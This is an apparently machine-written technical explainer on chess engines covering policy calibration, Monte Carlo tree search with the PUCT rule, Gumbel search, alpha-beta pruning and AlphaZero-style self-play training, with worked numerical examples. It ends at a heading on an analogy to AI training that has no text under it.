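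The evidence on earlier moves is less consistent. Tang and colleagues left them out of Maia-2 because they expected only small effects. Tarun Kumar S found that Otter gained 5.2 points from the last 20 half-moves, but without them it reached only 47.6%, well below Maia-2, which doesn't use them either, so some of the gain may have made up for a weak starting point. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial improvement when they added the seven previous positions, but no further improvement with 31. Earlier moves therefore probably help, though by less than Otter's figure suggests.

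### Calibration

Move-matching accuracy depends only on the network's top choice, so it does not test the probabilities. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 1.36 would change almost every probability but leave the accuracy unchanged.

A policy is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, when a network trained on human games gives moves a probability of 0.70, people should play them about 70% of the time. The policy with the lowest possible loss would be calibrated on data like its training data, but a real network may not reach that loss, so researchers have to test its calibration.

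The standard test sorts positions into bins by the probability of the top choice. For each bin, one compares the average probability with the share of positions in which the top choice was correct. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 positions from human games:

| Probability of top choice | Positions | Average probability | Share in which the person played it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
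| 0.25 to 0.50 | 400 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 300 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of positions in each bin:

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.032.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that the result depends on the number of bins. A low error also doesn't prove that a policy is useful. A network that gave its top choice a probability of 0.50 in every position and was right half the time would have an error of zero, but its probabilities would not distinguish an obvious recapture from a difficult decision. The usual test also considers only the top choice, so it can miss errors in the probabilities of the other moves.

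McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues published one such test for chess policies. They plotted accuracy against the probability of the top choice for the Maia network aimed at players rated 1900 and for their personalised networks, and concluded that this probability predicts accuracy well for all of them. They gave a graph but no figure for the error. The study covered blitz players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000, so it provides little evidence about stronger players.

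Other papers use "calibration" more loosely. Tarun Kumar S calls Otter's probabilities "better calibrated" because the human move is more often among its five most probable moves, but this measures top-five accuracy, not calibration. Zhang and colleagues report "skill calibration" for Allie, meaning that its playing strength is within 49 Elo points of its opponents' on average.

Tarun Kumar S also writes that Otter underpredicts blunders because they are rare and so have little weight in the loss, but rarity alone cannot be the reason. If people make a certain blunder in 5% of similar positions, it makes up 5% of the average target, and the policy with the lowest loss gives it a probability of 0.05. It will almost never be the top choice, so counting only top choices gives too few blunders. A fair check has to sample moves according to the policy's probabilities, as Dziwniel and Lu did. In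 positions where people had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with clock times 11.4%, and the network without them 9.5%. In this case, missing information accounted for most of the shortfall.

There appears to be no published calibration test for policies trained on search visits. Such a test would have to compare the policy's probability for each move with the move's average share of visits. If every search gives move A 60% of its visits, a policy of 0.60 for A is perfectly calibrated by that standard. A test that counted how often the search chose A would instead find a gap of 40 percentage points, because the search chooses A every time.

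## How tree search refines the network's choice

A search distributes its visits among the possible moves one at a time, and one move might end up with 60% of them. Each visit repeats the same cycle, and a single formula determines which moves it follows through the tree.

### One cycle of the search

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search, after older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaZero and Lc0 use the network's value instead. The program stores a tree of positions, which at first contains only the root. For every move in the tree, it keeps the prior, the visit count and the average of all evaluations below that move.

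*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides the cycle into four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest PUCT score in each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluation. It runs the network on the new position once, which gives the position's value and the priors for the moves from there. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
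4. Backup. It carries the value back along the path to the root, adds 1 to each visit count on the way and updates each average.

A value always refers to the side to move, so its sign has to change at each level. Suppose that a visit starts from the position with the check on b4, follows White's bishop move to d2 and Black's capture of that bishop, and reaches a position with White to move. The network gives this position a value of 0.20 on the scale from −1 to 1. This counts as −0.20 for Black's capture and as +0.20 for White's bishop move. If the bishop move had an average of 0.08 after three visits, the fourth changes it to 0.08 + (0.20 − 0.08)/4 = 0.11. Without the sign change, the search would favor replies by Black that are good for White.

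Because the program averages the values from its visits to a move, it takes several visits for the average to reflect a strong reply. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. If the network first values the move at 0.30, and every later visit follows the reply, which lowers the value to −0.50, the average is −0.34 after five visits and −0.46 after twenty. The mistaken first estimate makes up a smaller share of the average with each visit.

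### The PUCT rule

In each position on the path, the program computes a score for every legal move m:

score(m) = Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / (1 + n(m)).

Q(m) is the move's average value for the player who makes it, P(m) is its prior, and n(m) is its visit count. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term.

The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. Visiting a move shrinks its own bonus and, through √N, slightly raises the bonus of every other move, so any move with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit. The same rule applies to both players, so on the opponent's turns the visits concentrate on the opponent's best replies.

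An unvisited move has no average value yet, so the program has to assume one, which programmers call first-play urgency. According to Lc0's primer, AlphaZero assumes 0, which is a draw on the scale from −1 to 1. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero's values as running from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss. In a level position, assuming 0 makes an untried move look normal on the first scale but terrible on the second. Lc0 instead starts from the position's average value and subtracts an amount based on the total prior of the moves already visited, on the assumption that the remaining moves are probably worse.

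### Ten visits, step by step

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Every visit to A returns a value of 0.10, every visit to B returns 0.50, and every visit to C returns 0.00. In a real search, the values change as visits go deeper. The constant c is 1.5, and unvisited moves are assigned a value of 0. N is 0 before the first visit, which would make every bonus 0, so √N is set to 1 for that step. Braun's engine uses the same constant and exception.

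| Visit | √N | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.26 | B |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B |
| 6 | 2.24 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.34 | A |
| 7 | 2.45 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.37 | B |
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | B |
| 9 | 2.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.42 | A |
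| 10 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.45 | B |

The first two visits go to A because of its prior. These visits reduce A's bonus considerably, and the third visit goes to B. That visit gives B a value of 0.50, which raises its score to 0.89. After ten visits the counts are 4 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so B is now the search's choice, although the network gave A twice the prior of B.

C gets its first visit on the 21st, when A has 7 and B has 13.

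The reversal is quick here because B is much better than A. If B were worth only 0.20, it would need a total of about 85 visits to catch up, and an engine that stopped earlier would still play A.

### Why the engine plays the most-visited move

Once the budget is used up, Lc0 plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because an average can be based on very few visits. Suppose C's first visit, the 21st, returned 0.80 instead of 0.00. C would then have the highest average of the three, and an engine that chose by average would have to rely on a single run of the network, with none of the opponent's replies examined.

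A high visit count is harder to get by chance. The PUCT rule sends the next visits to C, and each one tests a further continuation. If the estimate was too high, C's average drops and the search visits other moves instead. If C really is worth 0.80, its visit count passes B's after thirteen more visits.

However, if the search budget runs out during those thirteen visits, the engine plays B even though it has already found a better move. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché et al., 2020) lists this among the weaknesses of visit counts at small budgets.

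### The cost of a low prior

An unvisited move that counts as 0 has only its bonus, c × P × √N. To get a visit, the bonus must exceed the score of the leading move, which is at least that move's value V. The move therefore has to wait until

N > (V / (c × P))².

With V = 0.50 and c = 1.5, this gives the following minimum waits:

| Prior | Visits before the first look |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 44 |
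| 0.01 | 1,111 |
| 0.001 | 111,111 |

Halving a move's prior quadruples the number of visits the search makes before first trying that move. The actual number is higher than this simple calculation gives, because the leading move also gets a bonus. If a position has two moves, with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the second gets its first visit after about 1,300 visits to the first. The Lc0 training games mentioned earlier used 600 nodes per move, so the search would never have visited the second move in such a position.

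The problem is worse further down the tree because the visits must reach the position itself, and a position two or three half-moves from the root receives only a fraction of the total. If it gets 2% of the visits, the search doesn't try a reply with a prior of 0.01 until the root has had more than 55,000 visits. If that reply is a refutation, the engine overrates its own move until then. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure in networks that give a probability near zero to sharp refutations because these were rare in self-play.

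There are several ways to shorten the wait:

- Flatten the priors. Lc0's softmax temperature of 1.36 raises the queen move in the example policy from 0.01 to about 0.025, which cuts the minimum wait from 1,111 visits to about 180.
- Start unvisited moves from a better value. If first-play urgency gives them 0.25 instead of 0, the gap to the leader is half as large and the wait falls to about 280 visits.
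- Change the assumed value during the search. The algorithm in *Modular Discovery* also perturbs narrow priors early on. It starts a low-prior move only about 0.1 below the position's value, and the deduction grows towards 0.5 as visits accumulate.

All of these spend visits on moves that are mostly bad, so they pay off only if the network misses good moves often enough.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested how well search makes up for a low prior. They collected puzzles in which an earlier layer of Lc0's network ranks the solution first but the final policy prefers a wrong move. They ran the search that Lc0 uses to generate its training games. The solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most-visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. At normal playing settings, the engine also found the solutions if it had enough nodes, but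 it needed more nodes than it did with a policy read from the second-to-last layer.

These puzzles are a favourable case for search, though. In 97% of them, the network already gave a higher value to the position after the solution than to the position after its own choice, so a single visit is enough to show that the solution is promising. A single visit would not reveal the strength of a quiet move whose merits appear only ten half-moves later.

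### Visit shares as a compromise

The worked example looks like a tug-of-war between priors and values, and Grill and colleagues showed that this can be made exact. Let y(m) be the share of the visits that goes to move m. The visit shares of an AlphaZero-style search approximate the shares that maximise

Σ y(m) × Q(m) − λ × Σ P(m) × ln(P(m)/y(m)).

The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn at random with probabilities y. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for departing from the prior. It is zero when the shares equal the priors, and it grows without limit if a move with a positive prior has a share close to zero. The weight of the penalty is

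λ = c × √N / (k + N),

where k is the number of legal moves. For large N this is close to c/√N, so a hundred times as many visits make the penalty a tenth as heavy.

To see where the result comes from, take the derivative of the expression with respect to y(m). It is Q(m) + λ × P(m)/y(m). If one counts an extra visit for every move, so that y(m) = (1 + n(m))/(k + N), this is exactly the PUCT score. Each visit therefore goes to the move where a slightly larger share would improve the total most. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the best shares in another way, as the ones that make all PUCT scores equal. If u is the common score, then

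y(m) = λ × P(m) / (u − Q(m)),

and u has to be the number that makes the shares sum to 1.

For the three moves of the example, the formula gives:

| Visits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the priors) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 100 | 19% | 78% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 92% | 1% |

After ten visits, the actual search had shares of 40%, 60% and 0%, about as close to the best shares as whole visits allow. Grill and colleagues give a limit on the error. If the best shares stayed fixed during the search, each visit share (with the extra visit counted) would differ from its best share by at most (k − 1)/(k + N). With 30 legal moves, this limit is under 5 percentage points after 600 visits but 72 points after ten. In a real search the best shares change as Q and λ do, so the limit is only a guide.

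If two moves have the same value, the formula divides visits between them in proportion to their priors, however long the search runs. When several moves are equally good, the search will therefore usually choose the one to which the network gave the highest prior, even though it has found no evidence that this move is better.

Since the formula needs only the values and the priors, a program can also use it directly. Grill and colleagues used it in place of visit shares and tested the change on Atari games and simulated movement tasks, but not on chess. It helped a great deal with around five simulations per decision and much less with 50.

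Frankston and Howard went further and dropped PUCT. Their program divides the visits at every position by the priors alone, then uses the formula to combine the results. A move with a prior of 0.01 gets about 10 of 1,000 visits, where PUCT might give it none, but a move that turns out well gets no extra visits to check it. The main gain is speed, because the program can determine in advance which positions it needs and send them to the graphics card in large batches. In Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. The other test games were Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, both much simpler than chess.

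### Gumbel search

With very few visits, search can make the choice worse. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves that have policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. An engine with two visits uses them on the two most probable moves, finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them. If it had skipped the search and drawn a move at random from the policy, it would have scored 0.2 on average.

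The program chooses candidate moves partly by chance. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's logit and keeps the moves with the highest totals. With this distribution, the move with the highest total is a random draw from the policy, the next is a draw from the remaining moves, and so on. The program then visits each candidate, adds to its total a term that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

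In the example, the third move is among the two candidates 48.6% of the time. If the value term is large enough to determine the choice whenever that happens, the average result rises from 0 to 0.486.

If the values are correct, this procedure does at least as well on average as the policy. Without the value term, the program would play the candidate with the highest total, which is a move sampled from the policy. The value term can replace that candidate only with one of equal or higher value.

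For larger budgets, Danihelka and colleagues replace PUCT at the root with a knockout procedure called Sequential Halving. With 200 visits and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of 50 visits. In the first round, each candidate gets about three visits, and the weaker half drops out. The remaining eight get about six more each, the last four about twelve more, and the last two 25 more.

The reason for the change is that PUCT comes from methods for gamblers choosing among slot machines, where every pull costs money and the gambler wants few bad pulls. At the root of a search, only the final choice matters and visiting a bad move only takes time, so it makes sense to test several candidates thoroughly.

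The evidence for Gumbel search comes mostly from other games. In Go on a 9×9 board, a program that used the ordinary search in training failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. In chess, Danihelka and colleagues tested only 400 simulations per move, where Gumbel search matched AlphaZero's search. Its advantage with few simulations could plausibly carry over to chess, but they did not test that.

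### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish uses minimax, without priors or averages, and alpha-beta pruning lets it skip most of the positions it would otherwise search. Suppose it has searched one move for White and found that it leads to +30 centipawns with best play. It turns to a second move, and the first reply it examines leads to −50. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −50 to White. Stockfish skips the other replies because they can't make the second move better than the first.

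How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search of six half-moves has 729 million final positions. If the program always examined the best move first, alpha-beta would need only about 54,000 of them to return the same score. If it examined the worst moves first, it would save almost nothing.

An AlphaZero-style engine gets its move order from its policy. Stockfish's NNUE network has no policy output, so Stockfish orders moves using rules of thumb and results from earlier in the search, such as which move was best at a smaller depth. Sadmine and colleagues use the word "policy" for the move Stockfish picks without a search, which doesn't involve probabilities.

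Plain alpha-beta never changes the search's result, but Stockfish adds other shortcuts. With these, a poor move order may also delay the discovery of a strong move, much as a low prior can in Lc0.

Minimax and averaging searches react differently to errors in the evaluation. Under minimax, a single refutation changes a move's score at once, while averaging takes many visits to do so. But one badly misjudged position can also determine the minimax score, an error that averaging would dilute. Stockfish partly guards against this with correction history, which adjusts the network's evaluations during the game according to patterns found in the search. Stockfish's developers refined the method for Stockfish 18. For Stockfish 19, they removed a second, smaller network, in use since version 16.1, because it performed poorly in some positions.

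### Recent changes to Lc0's search

Lc0 no longer follows the AlphaZero search exactly. Sandmann and colleagues describe a current version whose move score includes a term for the expected number of moves left in the game, which helps the engine finish off won positions. The engine can also stop searching early when no other move can catch up with the leading move.

A graphics card is efficient only if it evaluates many positions at once, so the search has to choose several paths before it knows the result of the first. Without an adjustment, PUCT would choose the same path each time. The usual solution, virtual loss, treats each unfinished visit as a loss until the network returns its value. Lc0 instead counts the unfinished visit but leaves the average value unchanged.

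Suppose that in the worked example, the program wants to choose three more visits at once after the tenth. Virtual loss sends them to B, A and C, while Lc0's method sends them to B, A and B, the same moves the search would have chosen one at a time. According to Lc0's primer, the drawback is that several visits more often end up at the same position, which wastes space in the batch.

Since 2025, users of Leela Chess Zero have also been able to choose between search algorithms. The release notes, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, list four. The default, "classic", is the tree search described above. "Policyhead" plays the network's top choice without exploring any continuation, and "valuehead" picks the move with the best value. The fourth, "dag-preview", searches a graph instead of a tree.

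A graph avoids duplicated work when different move orders reach the same position. For example, the position with the check on b4 also arises if White plays the c-pawn first and the d-pawn second. A tree stores this position once for each route and evaluates everything below it twice, while a graph stores it only once, so visits by one route also inform the other. The bookkeeping is harder because a position can have several parents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason related programs usually keep the tree, where visit counts stay consistent.

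According to a message from the Lc0 team reposted in *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), as of April 2026 the developers had optimised the graph search a good deal and expected to drop "preview" from its name. They had not decided whether to make it the default.

### Adding an engine's search to a human policy

Allie, the human-move network from the previous section, also refines its policy with an AlphaZero-style search. The search uses Allie's own policy and value, both trained on human games, but it hardly improves Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves.

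*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps the network and the search separate. Maia-3 first predicts the 16 moves a person is most likely to play. Stockfish then scores those moves, and a small second network adjusts their logits based on Maia-3's ranking and Stockfish's score, including how far each move scores below Stockfish's top choice. The adjustments are all zero before training, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3 and learns when to depart from it.

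In PUCT, the prior determines how much search a move gets. Here it only determines which 16 moves make the list, and few good moves are left out. Even players rated above 3000 on Lichess chose one of those 16 moves in 99.7% of positions.

The benefit depends heavily on the player's strength. This is how much Matilda reduced Maia-3's average loss on blitz and rapid games:

| Player's rating | Reduction in loss |
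|---|---|
| 2500 to 2600 | 0.5% |
| 2800 to 2900 | 4.3% |
| 2900 to 3000 | 11.9% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% |

In blitz games alone, the reduction above 3000 was 18.5%, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2500, Carlson supplied no engine scores, and Matilda predicted about as well as Maia-3.

Maia-3 is less reliable for very strong players, so some of this gain could have come from extra training on their games. Carlson checked this by training two smaller versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Stockfish's scores reduced the loss by a further 9.6% for players rated above 3000. Scores from an 800-node Lc0 search did nearly as well as Stockfish's, or better, for players rated up to 3000. Above that rating, they reduced the loss by 6.6%.

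The scores helped most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top move failed tactically and the player avoided it. Carlson concludes that strong players calculate, and that a policy trained on their moves doesn't fully capture the results of that calculation.

Another explanation is that strong players have memorised engine moves, or that some of them cheat. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for violations, but undetected cheating would still look like excellent calculation. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Go. A Go version of Matilda reduced the loss by 1.8% on professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs were available to copy, and by 2.2% on games from 2025. The difference between the two reductions is within the margin of error. For amateurs, the search made practically no difference.

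## Training the network on the results of its own search

The visit shares used as training targets usually rank the moves better than the priors did, as in the ten-visit example, where B overtook A. A network trained on these shares gives the next search in a similar position better priors.

### The self-play loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure for AlphaZero. The network starts with random weights, and the program repeats four steps:

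1. It plays games against itself. In each position, it runs a search guided by the current network and picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts.
2. It records each position with its visit shares. When the game ends, it adds the result to every position: 1 if the side to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It trains the network on a random sample of recent positions, fitting the policy to the visit shares and the value to the results.
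4. It uses the updated network to guide the searches in the next games.

At first, both of the network's outputs are meaningless. The only information comes from the rules, when a game or a line in the search reaches checkmate or a draw.

When learning chess, AlphaZero used 800 visits per search. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's own processors, while another 64 trained the network. AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of the time after about four hours of training.

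### The combined loss

A single loss covers both outputs. With z for the game's result, v for the value, y(m) for the visit share of move m, p(m) for its policy and θ for the weights, it is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ y(m) × ln p(m) + a × Σ θ².

The last term, with a small constant a, penalises large weights, which helps to keep the network from fitting accidental features of the sample.

Suppose a search of the position with the check on b4 gives 60% of its visits to knight c3, 30% to bishop d2, 10% to knight d2 and none to queen d2. With the example policy, the middle term is 1.06, and its minimum for these shares is 0.90. Its derivative with respect to a move's logit is p(m) − y(m). This is 0.33 − 0.60 = −0.27 for knight c3 and 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 for bishop d2, so training raises the logit for knight c3 and lowers the one for bishop d2. If White wins, the value of 0.10 adds (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81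 to the loss, and training raises the value too. Networks that output win, draw and loss probabilities usually have a cross-entropy term for the result instead of the squared error.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Two groups developed the loop independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast network that imitates it. The paper compares this to the way people build intuition by studying positions at length, then use that intuition to study better.

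DeepMind's version was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100–0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. They describe the loop as approximate policy iteration, after a classic algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and using that evaluation to improve it. DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

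### Why the loop should improve play

The argument for expecting improvement has three premises:

1. Search chooses better moves than the policy alone.
2. The network can learn to imitate the search.
3. The imitation also works in positions that did not occur in training.

None of these has to hold perfectly. If the search is 500 Elo points stronger than the policy and imitation loses 450 of them, the policy still gains 50. In the forum thread that chrisw started, Álvaro Begué made the same point about the targets, saying they only have to be better than the network's current guess.

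The gains continue only if a better policy also improves the next search. When Anthony and colleagues added their trained policy to a plain tree search for Hex, the new version won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the plain search's budget gave it a score of only 56%.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played its policy's top choice. But a search with few visits mostly follows its priors, so the network learns little from it, as Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on the Go program KataGo. Braun ran into a related problem in chess with a controller that gave more visits to difficult positions and fewer to easy ones. On average, the resulting visit shares were closer to those of a deep search than the shares from a fixed visit budget with similar computation, yet the networks trained on them were roughly 60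 to 100 Elo points weaker. This may be because the targets for the easy positions were accurate but only repeated what the network already predicted.

An inaccurate value can do more damage when training on it makes later values less accurate. An earlier version of Braun's program left late endgame positions out of the training data and searched them less. The engine often failed to convert winning endgames before the limit on game length, and the program had to label those unfinished games with a shallow search's estimate. The poor labels made the network worse at endgames, so even more games went unfinished. At worst, 27 to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36 to 38% of new training positions had such labels. The problem went away after Braun restored the endgames, added a full search at the cutoff and changed several other settings, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

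Imitating the search is hard because the network has to reproduce in one run a result that took the search hundreds or thousands of runs. In the first Hex experiment, the network's top move differed from the search's in about 47% of positions. Even so, after training on more positions, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it imitated. That search used random playouts and no network, so it was much easier to match than AlphaZero's search.

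The same experiment also compared training on only the move the search chose with training on each move's share of the search visits. The two networks had nearly the same error rate, 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search hardly prefers one move to another, training on visit shares penalises the network less for confusing them, so the training can focus on decisions that matter more.

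The third premise is the hardest to test, since the training positions come from the program's own games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and did so, even though KataGo's policy can compete with top professionals without any search. Presumably they reached kinds of positions that had rarely come up in KataGo's self-play.

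Because any of these assumptions can fail, AlphaGo Zero tested every new network in 400 games and used it for self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights. A lower training loss does not guarantee stronger play. Braun once replaced the current network with a larger one because its loss was lower, but the larger network turned out to be about 270 Elo points weaker.

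### When the loop stops

Suppose imitation is perfect, so that after each round the policy equals the visit shares. In the ten-visit example, A, B and C had values of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.00. If these values stay fixed and each search has 100 visits, the formula for the best visit shares gives:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one round | 19% | 78% | 3% |
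| After two rounds | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| After three rounds | 1% | 98% | under 1% |

The policy approaches 100% for B. At 100%, the search would return the policy unchanged, so further rounds would have no effect. Such a policy is called a fixed point of the loop.

The formula also shows what a fixed point requires. The visit shares are y(m) = λ × P(m) / (u − Q(m)), and at a fixed point y(m) = P(m). For every move with a probability above zero, it follows that

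Q(m) = u − λ.

The right-hand side is the same for all moves, so the search must rate all the moves the policy might play as equally good.

Bad play can meet this condition as well as perfect play can. A policy that gives move A a probability of 100% meets it, because there is no other move to compare. The softmax never outputs zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. If move B has a prior of 0.001, the search first tries it only after more than 4,444 visits, and AlphaZero's training searches used 800 visits. B therefore gets no visits, and training lowers its probability further.

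Wrong values can also sustain themselves. Suppose move A loses to a single reply, but the policy gives that reply so little probability that the search never examines it. The opponent uses the same network, so it misses the reply too. The games after A end well for the player who chose it, and training on those results keeps A's value high, because the value estimates the result between the current players, who both miss the reply.

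If several moves are equally good, the search keeps the proportions of their priors, so training on its results preserves whatever division of probability the network already gives them. The network's top choice among three drawing moves may therefore be an accident of its training.

A fixed point also depends on the search budget. When Braun's program searched the same positions with 600 and with 10,000 visits, it chose the same move in only 72.4% of them. Training on the longer search would therefore still change a policy that matched the shorter one exactly.

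### Exploration noise and temperature

To give neglected moves a chance, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root:

P(m) = 0.75 × p(m) + 0.25 × η(m).

The numbers η(m) sum to 1 and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which AlphaZero sets so that in chess a few moves usually get most of the total. If B, with its policy of 0.001, gets 0.20, its prior rises to about 0.05, and its first visit comes after about 20 others instead of several thousand. The search then finds that B is worth 0.50 and gives it most of the remaining visits, and training raises the network's probability for B. Every position in a self-play game is the root of its own search, so the noise can also uncover a neglected reply by the opponent.

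The random choice of moves in step 1 adds variety to the games. AlphaGo Zero used it only for the first 30 moves of each game. After that, it always played the most-visited move, which corresponds to a temperature close to zero.

Both kinds of randomness distort the training targets. If a losing move gets 5% of the visits, a program that chooses moves in proportion to visits plays it one time in 20, and the player's earlier positions in that game then count as losses too. The noise distorts the policy targets by promoting moves that are mostly bad. The search gives the bad moves a few visits before rejecting them, and the network learns to predict those visits.

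Noise also evens out the probabilities of equally good moves. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, with equal values and policy probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. With noise added, their shares of the search visits average 0.65 and 0.35. Repeated rounds of training bring both probabilities towards 0.50.

KataGo separates exploration from the training target. Once a root move has had a visit, KataGo guarantees it at least

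√(2 × P(m) × N)

visits, where N is the total so far. For a move with a prior of 0.05 in a search of 600 visits, the minimum is about 8. This gives a good move time to recover from a poor first evaluation. Before storing the visit shares, KataGo subtracts up to that number of visits from every move except the most-visited one, as long as PUCT would not have chosen those visits by itself. It also removes any move left with a single visit. Good moves keep their visits and most of the bad ones disappear from the target.

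In a test of about two days, KataGo without forced visits and pruning was 53 Elo points weaker, and Wu estimates that it would need about 1.25 times as much training to catch up. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, also found that another AlphaZero-style program learned faster when they added the method, though they call their evidence for combining the two approaches "not definitive". Braun's chess program also uses the method.

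Wu also found in informal tests that some alternatives to the PUCT formula made the program stronger in matches but disrupted its training. A formula that distributes visits well during a game therefore does not always produce good training targets.

### Fitting new networks to stored games

Self-play takes a lot of computation because every training position requires hundreds of network evaluations. Lc0's developers avoid most of this computation by training recent networks on games from an earlier self-play run.

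Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, used 500 million such games of about 200 positions each, or about 100 billion positions in total. An older network with roughly 100 million weights had played the games, searching 600 nodes per move. Training on about 15 billion examples drawn from these positions showed no sign of overfitting, and in early experiments using fixed data did not reduce quality. For a later network with 191 million weights, Monroe and colleagues used games from an April 2024 run and kept only those played after the older network's strength had levelled off.

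The new network became stronger than the one that produced its training data. This was possible because its targets came from the older network's searches, which were much stronger than that network's policy alone. The older network's design seems to matter less. Transformers trained on the games of convolutional networks, an older design, became practically as strong as those trained on those of other transformers.

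Training on stored games is equivalent to one round of the loop. An older network guided the searches that produced the targets, so the targets do not improve as the new network does. If the new network is weak in positions that the older one never reached, the stored games contain nothing to correct the weakness. Improving the network further will eventually require new games or deeper searches of the old positions.

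### Self-play on a small budget

Braun's 2026 project ran the full loop from random weights on one computer with eight consumer graphics cards. The final run took 2.5 days and cost $43.20 in rent, not counting earlier experiments. It produced 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth of AlphaZero's total, and a network with 6.32 million weights. The network reached 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 visits per move, on a scale based on Stockfish 13 with fixed node limits.

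With a small computing budget, playing more games leaves less time for searching each move. Training the value takes many games, because all the positions in a game share one result, while training the policy takes long searches. KataGo searches about a quarter of its moves in full and the rest quickly, and records only the full searches for training. This worked less well in chess. Braun tried 600 visits for a quarter of the moves and 150 for the rest, so the quick searches took up 43% of the work but produced no policy targets. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so there was less need for extra games to train the value. The final version searched every recorded move fully, with the number of visits rising from 300 to 600 during the run.

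Braun also concentrated training on positions where there was more to learn. Braun drew 70 per cent of the training samples with a preference for positions where the search had changed the policy most. About half of the games started from positions in earlier self-play games, and the first move was a plausible one the program had not yet tried there.

Progress eventually slowed almost to a halt. Over 9.2 hours of later training, the average rating with 64 visits per move rose only from 2,374 to 2,377. Search still improved greatly on the policy, so the loop had not reached a fixed point. More likely, the network could no longer learn from the search results, or the training data were too limited. Braun proposes larger networks, longer searches, fresher data and a larger store of positions, though a first attempt with a larger network only matched the smaller one.

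### An analogy for training AI systems

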